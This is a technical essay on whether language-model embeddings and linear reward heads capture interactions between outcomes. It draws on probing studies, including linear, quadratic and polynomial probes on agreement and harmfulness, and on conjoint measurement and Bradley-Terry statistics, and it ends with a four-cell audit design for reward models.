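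The combinations may also be useful to a model, as with "first name Michael and last name Jordan". If an embedding linearly encodes two yes-or-no features $a$ and $b$ and their product $ab$, a linear probe can also read their exclusive-or, which equals $a + b - 2ab$. The same holds for every yes-or-no function of the two features, because each is a weighted sum of $a$, $b$, $ab$ and a constant. According to later analysis of toy networks, the circuitry for one such function tends to make the others readable. A successful exclusive-or probe therefore shows that the network computed some non-additive function of the features, but not necessarily exclusive-or. Any such function is enough for a linear head to capture complementarity or substitution between them.

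These explanations make different predictions about bundles. If embeddings encode combinations because they are useful, the encoding should be strongest for things that mean something together, such as a left and right shoe. Interference should instead produce weak encodings of almost any combination.

Combinations accounted for little of the variance in Marks's data. The feature "not" aligned with the first principal component of the embeddings and "Alice" with the third, while their exclusive-or appeared only from the sixth onward. A regularised head would tend to underuse a direction with so little variance, as with the small product coordinate $\varepsilon$ earlier.

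Faintness also has an advantage, which Marks came to by asking why linear probes ever generalise. Suppose a head learns the value of A only from texts without B. In those texts, "A" and "exactly one of A and B" are the same property, so training divides the weight between the two directions. When B is present, the exclusive-or changes sign and works against A. If it varies $\varepsilon$ times as much as A does, the smallest weights that fit the training data leave A with this fraction of its value:

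$$\frac{1-\varepsilon^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

A would be worth nothing alongside B if their directions were equally strong, and it keeps 83% of its value when $\varepsilon = 0.3$. In both cases the head shows substitution that no annotator expressed. In Marks's experiments, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but one trained on plain statements transferred less well to negated ones.

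### Quadratic probes and controls

A quadratic probe weights products of pairs of coordinates as well as the coordinates themselves:

$$q(h) = b + \sum_i w_i h_i + \sum_{i \le j} Q_{ij} h_i h_j$$

A linear probe on $d$ coordinates has $d + 1$ parameters, and the products add another $d(d+1)/2$. For an embedding with 4,096 dimensions, like that of Skywork-Reward, that makes 4,097 parameters for the linear probe and about 8.4 million for the quadratic one. A low-rank quadratic probe is much smaller because it uses only $R$ products, each of two weighted sums:

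$$q_R(h) = b + w \cdot h + \sum_{r=1}^{R} \alpha_r\,(u_r \cdot h + c_r)(v_r \cdot h + e_r)$$

The probe has $2R(d+1) + R + (d+1)$ parameters, or 12,292 for rank 1 on the same embedding. With rank 1, the probe can use one sum to detect a left shoe and the other to detect a right shoe, then multiply them.

Comparing the two kinds of probe on the same combination helps to locate the information.

| Linear probe | Quadratic probe | Likely state of the embedding |
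|---|---|---|
| succeeds | succeeds | The combination is there, and a linear head can use it |
| fails | succeeds | Both ingredients are there, but a linear head cannot combine them |
| fails | fails | An ingredient is missing or encoded in a more complicated way, or the probe had too little data |

The gap between the linear and quadratic probes measures interaction information that is present but not linearly readable (the middle row). A large gap therefore favors a quadratic head over a linear one. It doesn't show that the network combined anything, since the quadratic probe can do the multiplication itself.

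A flexible probe can also succeed by memorising. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to detect this. A control task keeps the inputs but replaces the property of interest with a random label for each word, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can predict these labels well only by memorising them, so the evidence about the embedding is how much more accurate the probe is on the real task than on the control task.

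To measure how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to fit labels, the natural control for bundles would be to give each pair of outcomes a random label and keep it across every text that contains the pair. If a quadratic probe beats a linear one by as much on those labels as on real ones, the gap is not evidence that the embeddings encode interactions. Linear probes need the same check, because with 4,096 dimensions they can memorise random yes-or-no labels for all 4,950 pairs of a hundred outcomes, provided the embeddings point in sufficiently varied directions. Shuffling the network's weights, as Marks did, instead tests whether the information depends on pretraining.

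### Agreement between a subject and a verb

Lee and Kondor give a reason to probe for products rather than other nonlinear functions. Their result described earlier shows that models with identical outputs can differ in the coordinates of their hidden states, so they argue that what a family of probes can read should not depend on which coordinates a model uses. They prove that if a family with this property is a nonzero, finite-dimensional linear space of continuous functions, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree, as linear and full quadratic probes do.

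Selecting a few promising products does not satisfy this condition. In a 64-dimensional test, a probe with 50 selected products did far worse than a constant guess once the coordinates changed, while a full quadratic probe could be rewritten to give the same scores to within about $10^{-11}$. The theorem also requires the probes to form a linear space, so the sum of any two probes in the family must be in the family too. This excludes low-rank quadratic probes as a family of their own, and small neural networks with a fixed number of hidden units, even though such networks can handle a change of coordinates perfectly well. The theorem is therefore a reason to try products next, but not to prefer a rank-1 probe to a small network.

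The main experiment tested whether probes could detect when a subject and a verb agree in number, as "dogs" and "bark" do. Lee and Kondor trained 30 linear probes on individual words in Pythia, a family of small language models, to read properties such as number, tense and part of speech. They then paired a subject from one sentence with a verb from another and trained new probes on the pair's 60 scores, 30 for each word. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen agreeing pair gets a higher score than a randomly chosen disagreeing one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

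| Pythia model | Linear | Full quadratic | Rank-1 quadratic | Rank 1 minus linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| 160 million | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| 410 million | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

These gaps are large, but the design guarantees that a linear probe has no interaction to find. The probe's input concatenates the subject's scores with the verb's, which makes $\delta$ exactly zero. The network also never read the two words together, because they came from different sentences. The result shows that grammatical number is readable from each word and that a product is the right way to compare the two. It doesn't show whether a linear probe could read agreement from a transformer that had processed the subject and verb in the same sentence.

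Unequal frequencies would be enough to explain how an additive probe reaches 0.75 on a task that is essentially exclusive-or. If three quarters of the agreeing pairs are singular with singular, a probe that gives higher scores to pairs with fewer plurals will rank 75% of agreeing pairs above disagreeing ones, which always have exactly one plural. A linear probe that does better than chance is therefore evidence for $\delta$ only if all four combinations are equally common.

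The full quadratic probe did worse than the rank-1 probe, even though it can represent everything the rank-1 probe can. It reached at least 0.995 on its 4,000 training pairs, so it had largely memorised them. When Lee and Kondor trained probes on the two complete hidden states instead of the 60 scores, adding products of matching coordinates improved on the linear probe by only 3 to 9 points. With the same words and models, the gap ranges from 3 to 20 points depending on the probe, so it is risky to treat its size as an amount of information.

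In another test, the model read all the statements together, in inputs such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." The hidden state was taken from the last token. At every layer tested, exclusive-or of two letters needed a degree-2 probe and exclusive-or of three needed a degree-3 probe. But these probes again used separate scores for A, B and C, which omit most of the hidden state, so the test would have missed a direction for "A or B but not both" even if one existed.

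Policy mismatch, as Lee and Kondor call it, is an example closer to reward modelling. It occurs when a model complies with a risky request or refuses a harmless one. Refusal is good when the request is risky and bad when it is harmless, so the value of a response depends almost entirely on the interaction between risk and refusal. Given one score for the risk of the prompt and another for refusal in the response, a linear probe reached 0.906 and the rank-1 probe reached 0.976. A system that scores prompts and responses separately would need the product of the two scores, but a reward model reads the prompt and response in one pass, so its backbone may already have computed that product.

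### Higher degrees on whole prompts

*Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) trains classifiers to detect harmful requests from hidden states averaged over each prompt. The model has read the whole text, as is usual for a reward model. The paper's truncated polynomial classifier starts from a linear probe, freezes it, and adds terms of degree 2 to 5 one at a time, so users can stop at any degree. Each new degree is a weighted sum of $R$ powers of the form $(u_r \cdot h)^k$, which adds $R(d+1)$ parameters. With $R = 64$ and a hidden state of dimension $d = 5{,}376$, the whole classifier has about 1.38 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

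The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of harmful prompts that a probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. The validation prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts, and the test prompts come from a separate set.

| Model | Validation, linear | Validation, degree 5 | Test, linear | Test, degree 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
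| Qwen3 30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

On the test prompts, the extra terms added between 0.04 and 1.35 points. Qwen3's gain of 1.85 points on the validation set almost disappeared on the test prompts. For Gemma 3, however, accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points on requests for private information about individuals and on social stereotypes. On ToxicChat, a dataset with its own definition of harm, F1 rose from 46 to 58.

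Little evidence suggests that probes need degrees above 2. Compared with the degree-5 probe, a separate low-rank quadratic probe scored almost the same on Gemma 3 (88.79) and slightly better on Llama (84.78). Scores levelled off when Oldfield and colleagues continued to degree 10. Lee and Kondor found that degree 3 added at most 0.1 points of AUROC when probes had to recognise three properties at once, such as a plural noun that is the object of its sentence. Their result is weak evidence, because an additive score with a high threshold can already detect that all three properties are present. The linear probes scored between 0.956 and 0.993, which left little room for improvement.

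The two groups disagree about rank 1, which did best on agreement but could not reliably beat a linear probe on harmful prompts. Part of the reason is surely the task, since agreement is one product by construction and harmfulness is not. But the formulas also differ. Lee and Kondor multiply two different weighted sums, while Oldfield and colleagues raise a single one to a power, and in general it takes two squares to make one product:

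$$xy = \tfrac14\big[(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2\big]$$

Harmfulness clearly depends on combinations of words, since "kill" means something different with "my neighbour" than with "this Python process". Yet a linear probe on the averaged hidden states captures most of the harmfulness signal, and the gains over it are small. The network had probably already combined the words by the layer where the probe was applied. If so, this case belongs mostly in the top row of the earlier table.

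### Products of features and sums of roles

Using a probe requires choosing the combination in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder finds features without labels. It learns to rebuild each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and researchers then inspect the texts that activate each feature. Because the reconstruction is a sum, an ordinary autoencoder can represent "Starbucks" only as its own feature or as "star" plus "coffee". *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) adds products of two and three features to the reconstruction. Each pair of features then has a vector that appears only when both are active, which is in effect a $\delta$ for that pair.

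Koromilas and colleagues trained the method on four language models with 16,384 features each. In GPT-2 Small, 292,361 of roughly 50 million candidate pairs of the most active features had a non-negligible interaction. A language model graded 70,000 of these interactions on how well they matched the combined meaning of their parts, and 12% scored above 0.9. Good matches included "star" with "coffee" for Starbucks, and "genetic" with "mod" for genetically modified. The strength of an interaction had almost no correlation with how often the two features occurred together ($r = 0.06$). The researchers take this as a sign that the products capture meaning rather than frequency, though random interactions would also have a correlation near zero.

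Other results give less support to the idea that products make up much of the hidden state. The new autoencoder can represent everything an ordinary one can, and has more parameters, but its reconstruction error was lower in only 3 of 12 comparisons. Its individual features predicted the topic or sentiment of a text better, by about 8 points of F1 on average, but those features come from a linear encoder and are not products. Adding the plain sum of the vectors for "Canada" and "oil" to GPT-2's hidden states made it write about the Keystone pipeline, but the rest of GPT-2 combined the two concepts, not the added vector.

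All the pairwise products share 64 output directions, which Koromilas and colleagues report are enough to capture most of the interaction structure. With 16,384 features, there are 134 million pairs. If the interactions in a real embedding were confined to 64 dimensions, a linear reward head could set the weights on at most 64 of them independently, and those weights would determine the rest.

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, give a nearly opposite account. They represent a sentence as a sum of bindings, each the product of a vector for a word (the filler) and a vector for its position in the sentence (the role). "The actor will see the chef" becomes actor-as-subject plus see-as-verb plus chef-as-object. The products distinguish this sentence from "the chef will see the actor". But the sum has one term per role and no term for two roles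 together, so changing the subject moves the embedding by the same amount whatever the object is, and $\delta$ is zero between constituents.

On simple sentences built from 77 occupations and five verbs, this formula explained more than 90% of the variance in the embeddings of three text-embedding models. It explained more than 60% for three ordinary language models, using their embeddings at the final full stop. Reward models usually start from ordinary language models, so they have more room for interactions than text-embedding models do.

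Even the 90% leaves a fair amount unaccounted for. Zhang and McCoy compared how the embedding moved when they made the same change of subject in different sentences. In ModernBERT, one of the text-embedding models, these movements had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, where 1 means the same direction. The difference between two such movements is exactly $\delta$. If they are equally long, a cosine of 0.89 makes $\delta$ about 47% as long as either movement, since $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.89} \approx 0.47$. So an embedding that looks additive can still have sizable interactions, although we can't tell from this calculation whether they mean anything.

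### Facts and values

The evidence makes it very likely that $\delta$ is non-zero for many pairs of features in language models. A reward head has a harder task than a probe, because it must assign the right value to every combination with a single set of weights, whereas a probe learns separate weights for each one.

A linear probe can detect combinations of facts in an embedding even when no linear head can value those combinations correctly. In the earlier example, shoes and drinks shared one product coordinate, so no linear head on that embedding could value both pairs correctly. Yet a single probe with weights of 1 on the four items and −2 on the shared coordinate detects "exactly one shoe" and "exactly one drink" without error.

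A better test would fit one linear probe to the interaction values of many pairs, some complements and some substitutes, and check it on pairs it had not seen. As a control, the same probe would be fitted to values shuffled among the pairs. None of the experiments above ran this test. Marks trained a new probe for each exclusive-or, and the agreement and harmfulness experiments each tested a single property.

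An embedding also needs more dimensions for values than for facts. A theorem of Jürgen Forster implies that making every exclusive-or among $n$ features linearly readable, including those of three or more features, takes at least about $2^{n/2}$ dimensions. An embedding with 4,096 dimensions could therefore do this for at most 24 features. When every subset of outcomes can have its own value, 12 outcomes already require all 4,096 dimensions.

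Most probes only have to put a text on the correct side of a threshold, but a reward head has to get the size of an interaction right. Lee and Kondor's experiment on areas illustrates how easy it is to miss an interaction. They embedded the width and height of rectangles, each between 0 and 1, in 64 dimensions and trained probes to predict the area. The area is a pure product, yet a linear probe explained 85% of its variance. In theory, the best additive formula, $(w+h)/2 - 1/4$, explains six sevenths of the variance, even though it has no interaction term. It gives the largest rectangle an area of 0.75 instead of 1 and the smallest −0.25 instead of 0. A linear reward head could predict most preferences about as well and still get every interaction wrong.

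The choice of layer also matters. Marks probed layer 14 of 40 and Lee and Kondor mostly used middle layers, while the usual reward head reads the last layer, which pretraining shaped for predicting the next word. A combination that is easy to read from a middle layer may be harder to read from the last one. Training the whole backbone could make it easier to read there, but this isn't possible when the backbone is frozen.

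A reward head has to learn the sign and size of an interaction between outcomes from preference comparisons, because they depend on what people want, which is not in the text of the response. For example, an embedding can record that a response offers both coffee and tea, but a probe for this combination will be equally accurate whether people value the pair at more or less than the sum of the two.

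## Which comparisons reveal an interaction

Suppose people rank a pair of shoes first, the two single shoes tied for second, and no shoes last. Values of 0 for no shoes, 1 for either single shoe and 10 for the pair produce this ranking and make the shoes complements. The ranking is the same if the pair is worth 2, which makes the values additive, or 1.5, which makes the shoes substitutes. Training a reward model only to reproduce the ranking therefore doesn't favor 10 over 2 or 1.5, even if the model's embedding has a coordinate for the pair.

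Researchers in conjoint analysis have worked on this problem since the 1960s. They infer the value of attributes from choices between profiles, which are descriptions of a product, a political candidate or anything else whose attributes they can vary. Two responses to one prompt are also a pair of profiles, so much of what these researchers have learned about informative comparisons applies to reward models.

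### What a ranking leaves open

The problem with the shoe example is general. Economists call a utility function supermodular if it has no negative interactions, and many have used this as the definition of complementary goods. Chambers and Echenique (2006), in *Supermodularity is not Falsifiable*, prove that if a person always prefers more to less, some supermodular function reproduces that person's entire ranking of a finite set of bundles. For example, replacing each value $v$ with $e^{kv}$ for a large $k$ stretches the top of the scale until the value of the full bundle outweighs everything else in the double difference, which makes every interaction positive. Replacing $v$ with $-e^{-kv}$ stretches the bottom instead and makes every interaction negative. Neither change affects the ranking. Even cubing turns the additive values 0, 1, 1 and 2 into the 0, 1, 1 and 8 of the drug-dose example.

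Purchases at different prices do not reveal an interaction either. Chambers and Echenique show that if any utility function can explain a consumer's purchases, a supermodular one can. So even for coffee and sugar, the textbook complements, assuming supermodularity adds no testable prediction on its own.

A ranking is sometimes enough to determine the sign of an interaction. In the tablet example, telling the patient to take the tablet in the morning helps if the response has no other instruction and harms if it already says "in the evening". No increasing change of scale can turn a gain into a loss, so the interaction is negative on every scale. The same is true if the gain falls to zero. Chambers and Echenique show that no supermodular function can represent the values 0, 1, 1 and 1 for neither good, the first, the second and both, because the second good adds something on its own and nothing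 next to the first. With two outcomes that are either present or absent, these are the only cases in which a ranking rules out additive values. A right shoe never makes a left shoe worse or worthless, so for shoes we need more than a ranking.

### Choice frequencies

How often people choose each option contains more information than which one they prefer. Suppose people choose AB over A 95% of the time, and B over neither 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of each choice equal a difference in value:

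$$v(AB) - v(A) = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} \approx 2.94, \qquad v(B) - v(\varnothing) = \ln\frac{0.62}{0.38} \approx 0.49$$

Both differences are the value of adding B, once with A present and once without it. Subtracting one from the other gives the interaction, 2.94 − 0.49 = 2.45 log-odds, so A and B are complements. (This assumes that the same kind of people make both comparisons, because differences between people can mimic complementarity.)

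With 100 choices in each comparison, the standard error of this estimate is about 0.50, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 1.5 to 3.4. Most of the uncertainty comes from the lopsided comparison, where only five people chose the less popular option. If three had chosen it instead of five, the estimate would rise by 0.53.

The size of the interaction depends on the logistic rule. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) describes a family of models in which the chance of choosing one option is some increasing function of the difference in value. One member is Thurstone's 1927 model, which uses the normal curve. Under it, the same percentages give an interaction of 1.34 in that model's units. But the sign here is the same under every model in the family, because 95% is more than 62% and each percentage measures the effect of adding B.

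Other comparisons lack this advantage. Suppose A beats neither 80% of the time, B beats neither 80% of the time, and AB beats neither 95% of the time. The logistic rule gives an interaction of +0.17, while the normal curve gives −0.04. Bradley reports that the two models give very similar results in practice, and both interactions here are small. But their signs differ, so whether the outcomes count as complements depends on the model. It is therefore safer to compare AB with A, and B with neither, than to compare A, B and AB each with neither.

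Win percentages are a poor scale for detecting interactions. Suppose A and B are each worth 1.39 log-odds and do not interact. Against a response with neither, a response with only one of them wins 80% of the time, a response with both wins 94%, and another response with neither wins 50%. The double difference is 94 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −16 percentage points, which falsely suggests substitution. It is negative only because a percentage cannot exceed 100.

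A bounded rating scale has the same ceiling. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the usual score with a probability distribution over a finite set of ratings, partly because Bradley-Terry scores reflect relative preference and not absolute quality. It reports higher accuracy on several benchmarks with this method. But suppose the ratings run from 1 to 9, a response with neither outcome deserves a 3, and either outcome alone deserves a 7. The bundle can get at most a 9, so the interaction can't be higher than −2, however much people like the bundle.

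Log-odds have no upper limit, but large gaps take many comparisons to measure. The pair of shoes is worth 9 more than a left shoe, so only about one person in 8,100 would choose the left shoe. If 100 people all choose the pair, the best-fitting gap is infinite. Sun and colleagues conclude from their error bounds that comparisons should be between responses of fairly similar value. One solution is a bridge, an option worth about 5.5 that people compare with both the pair and the left shoe. Each gap is then 4.5, and about one person in 91 chooses the less valuable option. Bradley shows that such indirect comparisons are valid as long as the comparisons are connected, meaning that no group of options is cut off from the rest. In a taste test of four versions of a product, two versions were never compared directly, and the model ranked them using their comparisons with the other two.

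Annotators' attention can also distort the log-odds. Sun and colleagues represent an annotator's ability as a factor that multiplies the gap in value, and only the product of the two can be estimated from choices. Suppose B is worth 1 in both contexts, but the ability factor is 2 when A is present and 1 when it is absent. B will then win 88% of the time next to A and 73% without it, and the estimated interaction will be +1 entirely because of the difference in ability. This could easily happen with real responses, since a reader may check the unit of a dose only after finding that the number is right.

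### The constant for each prompt

Bradley-Terry scores are determined only up to a constant for each prompt. This constant cancels out of the interaction when all four responses answer the same prompt, and it can also cancel when they answer two different prompts. If AB and A answer prompt 1, and B and the response with neither outcome answer prompt 2, the constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ both cancel because each comparison stays within one prompt. The result is the effect of B with A in prompt 1 minus its effect without A in prompt 2, which equals the interaction only if B would have the same effect in both prompts under the same conditions. If AB and the response with neither outcome answer prompt 1, and A and B answer prompt 2, the constants don't cancel, and the double difference contains an error of $2(c_1 - c_2)$, which could have any size and either sign.

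Comparisons between responses to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues also argue for collecting them, but because they expect larger gaps in value across prompts than within one, and annotators label larger gaps more reliably. In their example, with normally distributed values, annotators label 67% of comparisons correctly at one level of spread and ability, and 84% when the product of variance and squared ability is ten times as large. Very wide gaps do not help reveal interactions, though, and it would be hard to interpret an annotator's preference for a good recipe over a mediocre diagnosis.

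### Trade-offs against a third good

Two choices can reveal the sign of an interaction without any assumption about percentages. Suppose someone with no shoes is indifferent between a right shoe and one coin. If the same person prefers the right shoe to the coin after being given a left shoe, the right shoe must be worth more with the left shoe than without it.

In symbols, let $g(m)$ be the value of having $m$ coins, and let B be the right shoe. The two answers are

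$$v(B) + g(m) = v(\varnothing) + g(m+1), \qquad v(AB) + g(m) > v(A) + g(m+1)$$

Subtracting the equation from the inequality leaves $v(AB) - v(B) > v(A) - v(\varnothing)$, which is complementarity. Each extra coin need not be worth the same, because both choices involve the same step from $m$ to $m+1$, but that step must be worth the same whether or not the person has a left shoe. This is consistent with the earlier results, which concern rankings of the goods alone. Here the value of coins is assumed to add to the value of the other goods, so coins can be used to measure differences in that value.

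For a drug-dose response, the third good could be brevity. We could test whether people accept more extra words to get the correct unit when the number is right than when it is wrong. The assumption is easier to doubt here than with coins, since extra words may be more annoying in a useless answer.

### Additive conjoint measurement

Rankings can be used to test whether two attributes add, if each has at least three levels. Physicists can establish that weight is additive by weighing two lumps of clay together, but attitudes can't be physically combined and measured this way. In *Simultaneous conjoint measurement* (1964), R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey worked out the theory and showed that the order of the combinations can be enough to measure both attributes on a common scale. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer describe the question as whether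 a monotone rescaling can remove the interaction.

The best-known test is double cancellation. The table ranks nine invented responses to a homework question, from 1 (worst) to 9 (best).

| | No explanation | Short explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Partly right answer | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Right answer | 5 | 8 | 9 |

Nothing crosses: a better answer always helps, and so does a longer explanation. Now assume that each response is worth the value of its answer plus the value of its explanation, and look at two comparisons:

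- A partly right answer with no explanation (3) beats a wrong answer with a short one (2). So partly right + none > wrong + short.
- A right answer with a short explanation (8) beats a partly right answer with a full one (7). So right + short > partly right + full.

When we add the two inequalities, "partly right" and "short" cancel, which leaves right + none > wrong + full. But in the table, a wrong answer with a full explanation (6) ranks above a right answer with none (5). No additive values can produce this ranking, so changing the scale cannot remove the interaction.

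Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because Perline and colleagues note that some tables satisfy double cancellation and still aren't additive. The test also can't be applied directly to two outcomes that are only present or absent, because they form a two-by-two table. But it can check the ruler in the shoe example, with "no shoes", "left shoe" and "both shoes" as rows and three amounts of money as columns. A violation would show that the value of a coin depends on the shoes.

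Real choices are noisy, and the original theory did not allow for error. Perline and colleagues proposed the Rasch model as a practical version. In this model, the log-odds of passing a test item equal the person's ability plus the item's easiness, much as log-odds in the Bradley-Terry model equal a difference of values. They applied it to 490 released prisoners, scored on nine yes-or-no items from a parole form. They also ran a program that searched for the monotone rescaling that made the table most nearly additive. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.997 for people and 0.985 for items, so the log-odds scale did about as well as a freely chosen one.

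This additive model fit well overall, even suspiciously well, and eight of the nine items passed individual tests. But six of the nine failed when Perline and colleagues tested whether each item was equally easy, relative to the others, for people with low and high scores. An additive model can therefore pass an overall test of fit while most of its parts interact. The data were records of people's lives rather than preferences, but the same problem seems just as relevant to a reward model with good average accuracy.

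### Designs that hide interactions

Researchers rarely show people every combination of outcomes. Eight outcomes, each present or absent, form 256 combinations, and showing all of them lets a researcher estimate 8 main effects, 28 interactions between pairs and 219 interactions among three or more outcomes. A main effect is the contribution of one outcome averaged over the presence and absence of the others. Fractional factorial designs use a subset of the combinations, and the smallest, called main-effects designs, can estimate only the main effects.

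ReliaWiki's *Two Level Fractional Factorial Designs* gives the usual justification, the sparsity of effects principle. Under this principle, a few main effects and low-order interactions explain most results. It is a working assumption for choosing which factors to study further, and it doesn't imply that pairwise interactions are negligible.

A drug-dose response can have the correct number (A), the correct unit (B), and a friendly greeting that nobody cares about (C). These three features have eight possible combinations, and a small design that uses four of them can go wrong.

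| Correct number | Correct unit | Greeting | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 0 |
| yes | no | no | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | 8 |

Each attribute is present in half of the rows, and each pair of attributes is balanced too, so the design looks fair. The average value is 4 with a greeting and 1 without, which gives the greeting a main effect of 3. The number and the unit each get 4. The additive formula

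$$v = -3 + 4a + 4b + 3c$$

reproduces all four values exactly, so no test on these rows can reveal a problem. Yet the greeting is worth nothing. It is present exactly when the number and unit are both right or both wrong, so the design cannot separate its effect from their interaction. Statisticians say that the two are confounded. For a correct dose without a greeting, the formula predicts 5 instead of 8, and for a greeting with the right number and the wrong unit it predicts 4 instead of 1.

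ReliaSoft's *Experiment Design and Analysis Reference* describes the remedy, a fold-over, which adds the same four rows with every "yes" and "no" reversed. In the new rows the greeting has an effect of 1 − 4 = −3. The average over both halves is 0, the greeting's true effect, and half the difference between them is 3, the part that belongs to the interaction. (It is 3 and not 6 because an average effect in this kind of design contains half of the double difference.)

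*Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes a chemist who completely confounds temperature with catalyst by always running a reaction either at 250° with 1.0% catalyst or at 200° with 1.5%. The chemist can't tell from these runs which of the two changed the yield. Preference data have the same flaw if good responses always contain both A and B and bad ones contain neither. The data may then give a good estimate of A and B's combined value, but we can't tell how much of it comes from A, from B or from their interaction.

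### Conjoint studies and averages

Political scientists now widely use conjoint experiments and usually report the average marginal component effect. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines it as the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute changes and the others stay fixed, averaged over respondents, rival profiles and the joint distribution of the other attributes.

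This average exists whether or not attributes interact, but when they do, it depends on the mix of profiles. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) makes this explicit by attaching weights to the main effect, one for each combination of the other factors. If a left shoe adds 1 on its own and 9 alongside a right shoe, its main effect is 5 when half of the profiles include a right shoe and 1.8 when a tenth do. An additive reward model has the same problem because the weight it learns for an outcome depends on which other outcomes appeared with it in training.

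An outcome that matters a great deal can also have an average effect of zero. In the tablet example, "in the morning" adds 1 without the evening instruction and subtracts 1 with it. *Using Machine Learning to Test Causal Hypotheses in Conjoint Analysis* (2022) warns that a narrow confidence interval around zero rules out only a strong marginal effect. It proposes testing whether a factor matters in any way, using flexible machine-learning models that need no assumption about interactions. Such a test would detect that "in the morning" matters, but it would not show which other outcome it interacts with.

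Researchers can estimate the interaction itself in several ways. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026), a study of whether language-model agents can replace human respondents, measures the effect of one attribute only among profiles with a given value of another. The difference in this effect between two such groups is an interaction, but it is in percentage points and subject to the ceiling described above. *Estimating Heterogeneous Causal Effects of High-Dimensional Treatments* (2022) instead models the log-odds with a coefficient for every level of every attribute and every pair of levels, separately for each cluster of respondents. This requires many coefficients. Eight attributes with three levels each have 16 independent main effects and 112 independent pairwise interactions for each cluster.

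Prompts need separate treatment. *Identifying Subgroup and Context Effects in Conjoint Experiments* (2025) argues against treating the context of a choice as another attribute, because researchers randomise a profile's attributes independently but not the context. A reward model's prompt is such a context, since it can change what each outcome is worth.

Additive models often predict choices well, but this is weak evidence against interactions. In the earlier example, the interaction is 2.45. If A alone has the same value as B alone, and people compare all six pairs of the four responses equally often, the best additive model predicts that AB beats A about 80% of the time and that B beats the response with neither about 80% of the time. The true figures are 95% and 62%. The additive model still picks the more popular response in every pair that has one, so its accuracy is 76.8%, the same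 as that of a model with the interaction. Detecting the difference requires a measure that uses the predicted probabilities, such as the training loss.

*JudgeProfile* (2026) describes each language model judge by a set of weights on attributes of the response, combined linearly on the log-odds scale. For three of the four judges, fine-tuning on all the data did better than changing the weights. *JudgeProfile* suggests that interactions may explain the gap, but so may weights that vary with the query. Fine-tuning could also have made the judges better at recognising the attributes, so the gain can't be used to measure interaction.

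### The four cells in reward-model data

We call the four cases (neither, A alone, B alone, both) cells. With values $v = v_0 + \alpha a + \beta b + \gamma ab$ as before, each comparison between two cells reveals a different combination of the coefficients.

| Comparison | Difference in value |
|---|---|
| A and neither | $\alpha$ |
| B and neither | $\beta$ |
| A and B | $\alpha - \beta$ |
| AB and A | $\beta + \gamma$ |
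| AB and B | $\alpha + \gamma$ |
| AB and neither | $\alpha + \beta + \gamma$ |

Only two of the fifteen possible pairs of comparisons determine $\gamma$. One pair is AB versus A and B versus neither, and the other is AB versus B and A versus neither. Without one of these pairs, determining $\gamma$ takes at least three comparisons that together connect all four cells. If one cell is absent from the data, comparisons among the other three cannot determine $\gamma$, however many there are.

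In standard preference data, a language model writes two responses to each prompt, so each prompt covers at most two of the four cells. Even with four responses per prompt, all four cells appear for only 9.4% of prompts if A and B are independent and each is present in half of the responses. If each is present in a tenth of the responses, the figure drops to 0.16%.

So the model has to combine comparisons from different prompts, and the useful ones are scarce. Suppose A and B each appear independently in a tenth of the responses, and annotators make 100,000 comparisons:

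- About 67,000 compare two responses from the same cell and reveal nothing about A or B.
- About 14,600 compare B with neither.
- About 180 compare AB with A, and another 180 compare AB with B.

Even if the responses in the 180 comparisons of AB with A differed only in B, a 95% win rate would give a standard error of 0.34 for the gap between AB and A alone. In practice, the responses also differ in length, tone and topic. A better language model does not solve the problem, because if it includes each outcome 90% of the time, responses with neither outcome become scarce, and only 180 comparisons are between B and neither.

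Confounding also depends on the language model that writes the responses. If it tends to write longer answers when it gets both the number and the unit right, length can account for part of the interaction, as the greeting did. A head trained on such data might then reward long answers even when either the number or the unit is wrong.

### A four-cell audit

An audit avoids these gaps by constructing the missing responses. It measures the interaction in a trained reward model and compares it with people's choices.

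1. **Fix the outcomes.** Choose A and B, and write down what counts as having each one. "Gives the correct unit" is checkable, whereas "is careful" probably isn't.

2. **Write the four responses.** For each prompt, start from one response and edit only A and B. Keep the length and tone as similar as possible, and write a few paraphrases of each cell, because wording affects scores. Bradley found that when the Bradley-Terry model fits badly, an option often has some characteristic that the others lack, and a bundle that needs an extra linking sentence could easily have one.

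3. **Check the cells.** Ask people who don't know the purpose of the audit which outcomes each response has. An "A alone" response that hints at B would shrink the interaction.

4. **Score them and take the double difference.** Use the raw score, before any step that squeezes it into a fixed range. If the four cells score 1.0, 1.8, 1.6 and 3.1, the interaction is 3.1 − 1.8 − 1.6 + 1.0 = 0.7. For a judge that only picks winners, estimate the log-odds from repeated choices between AB and A and between B and neither, in both orders.

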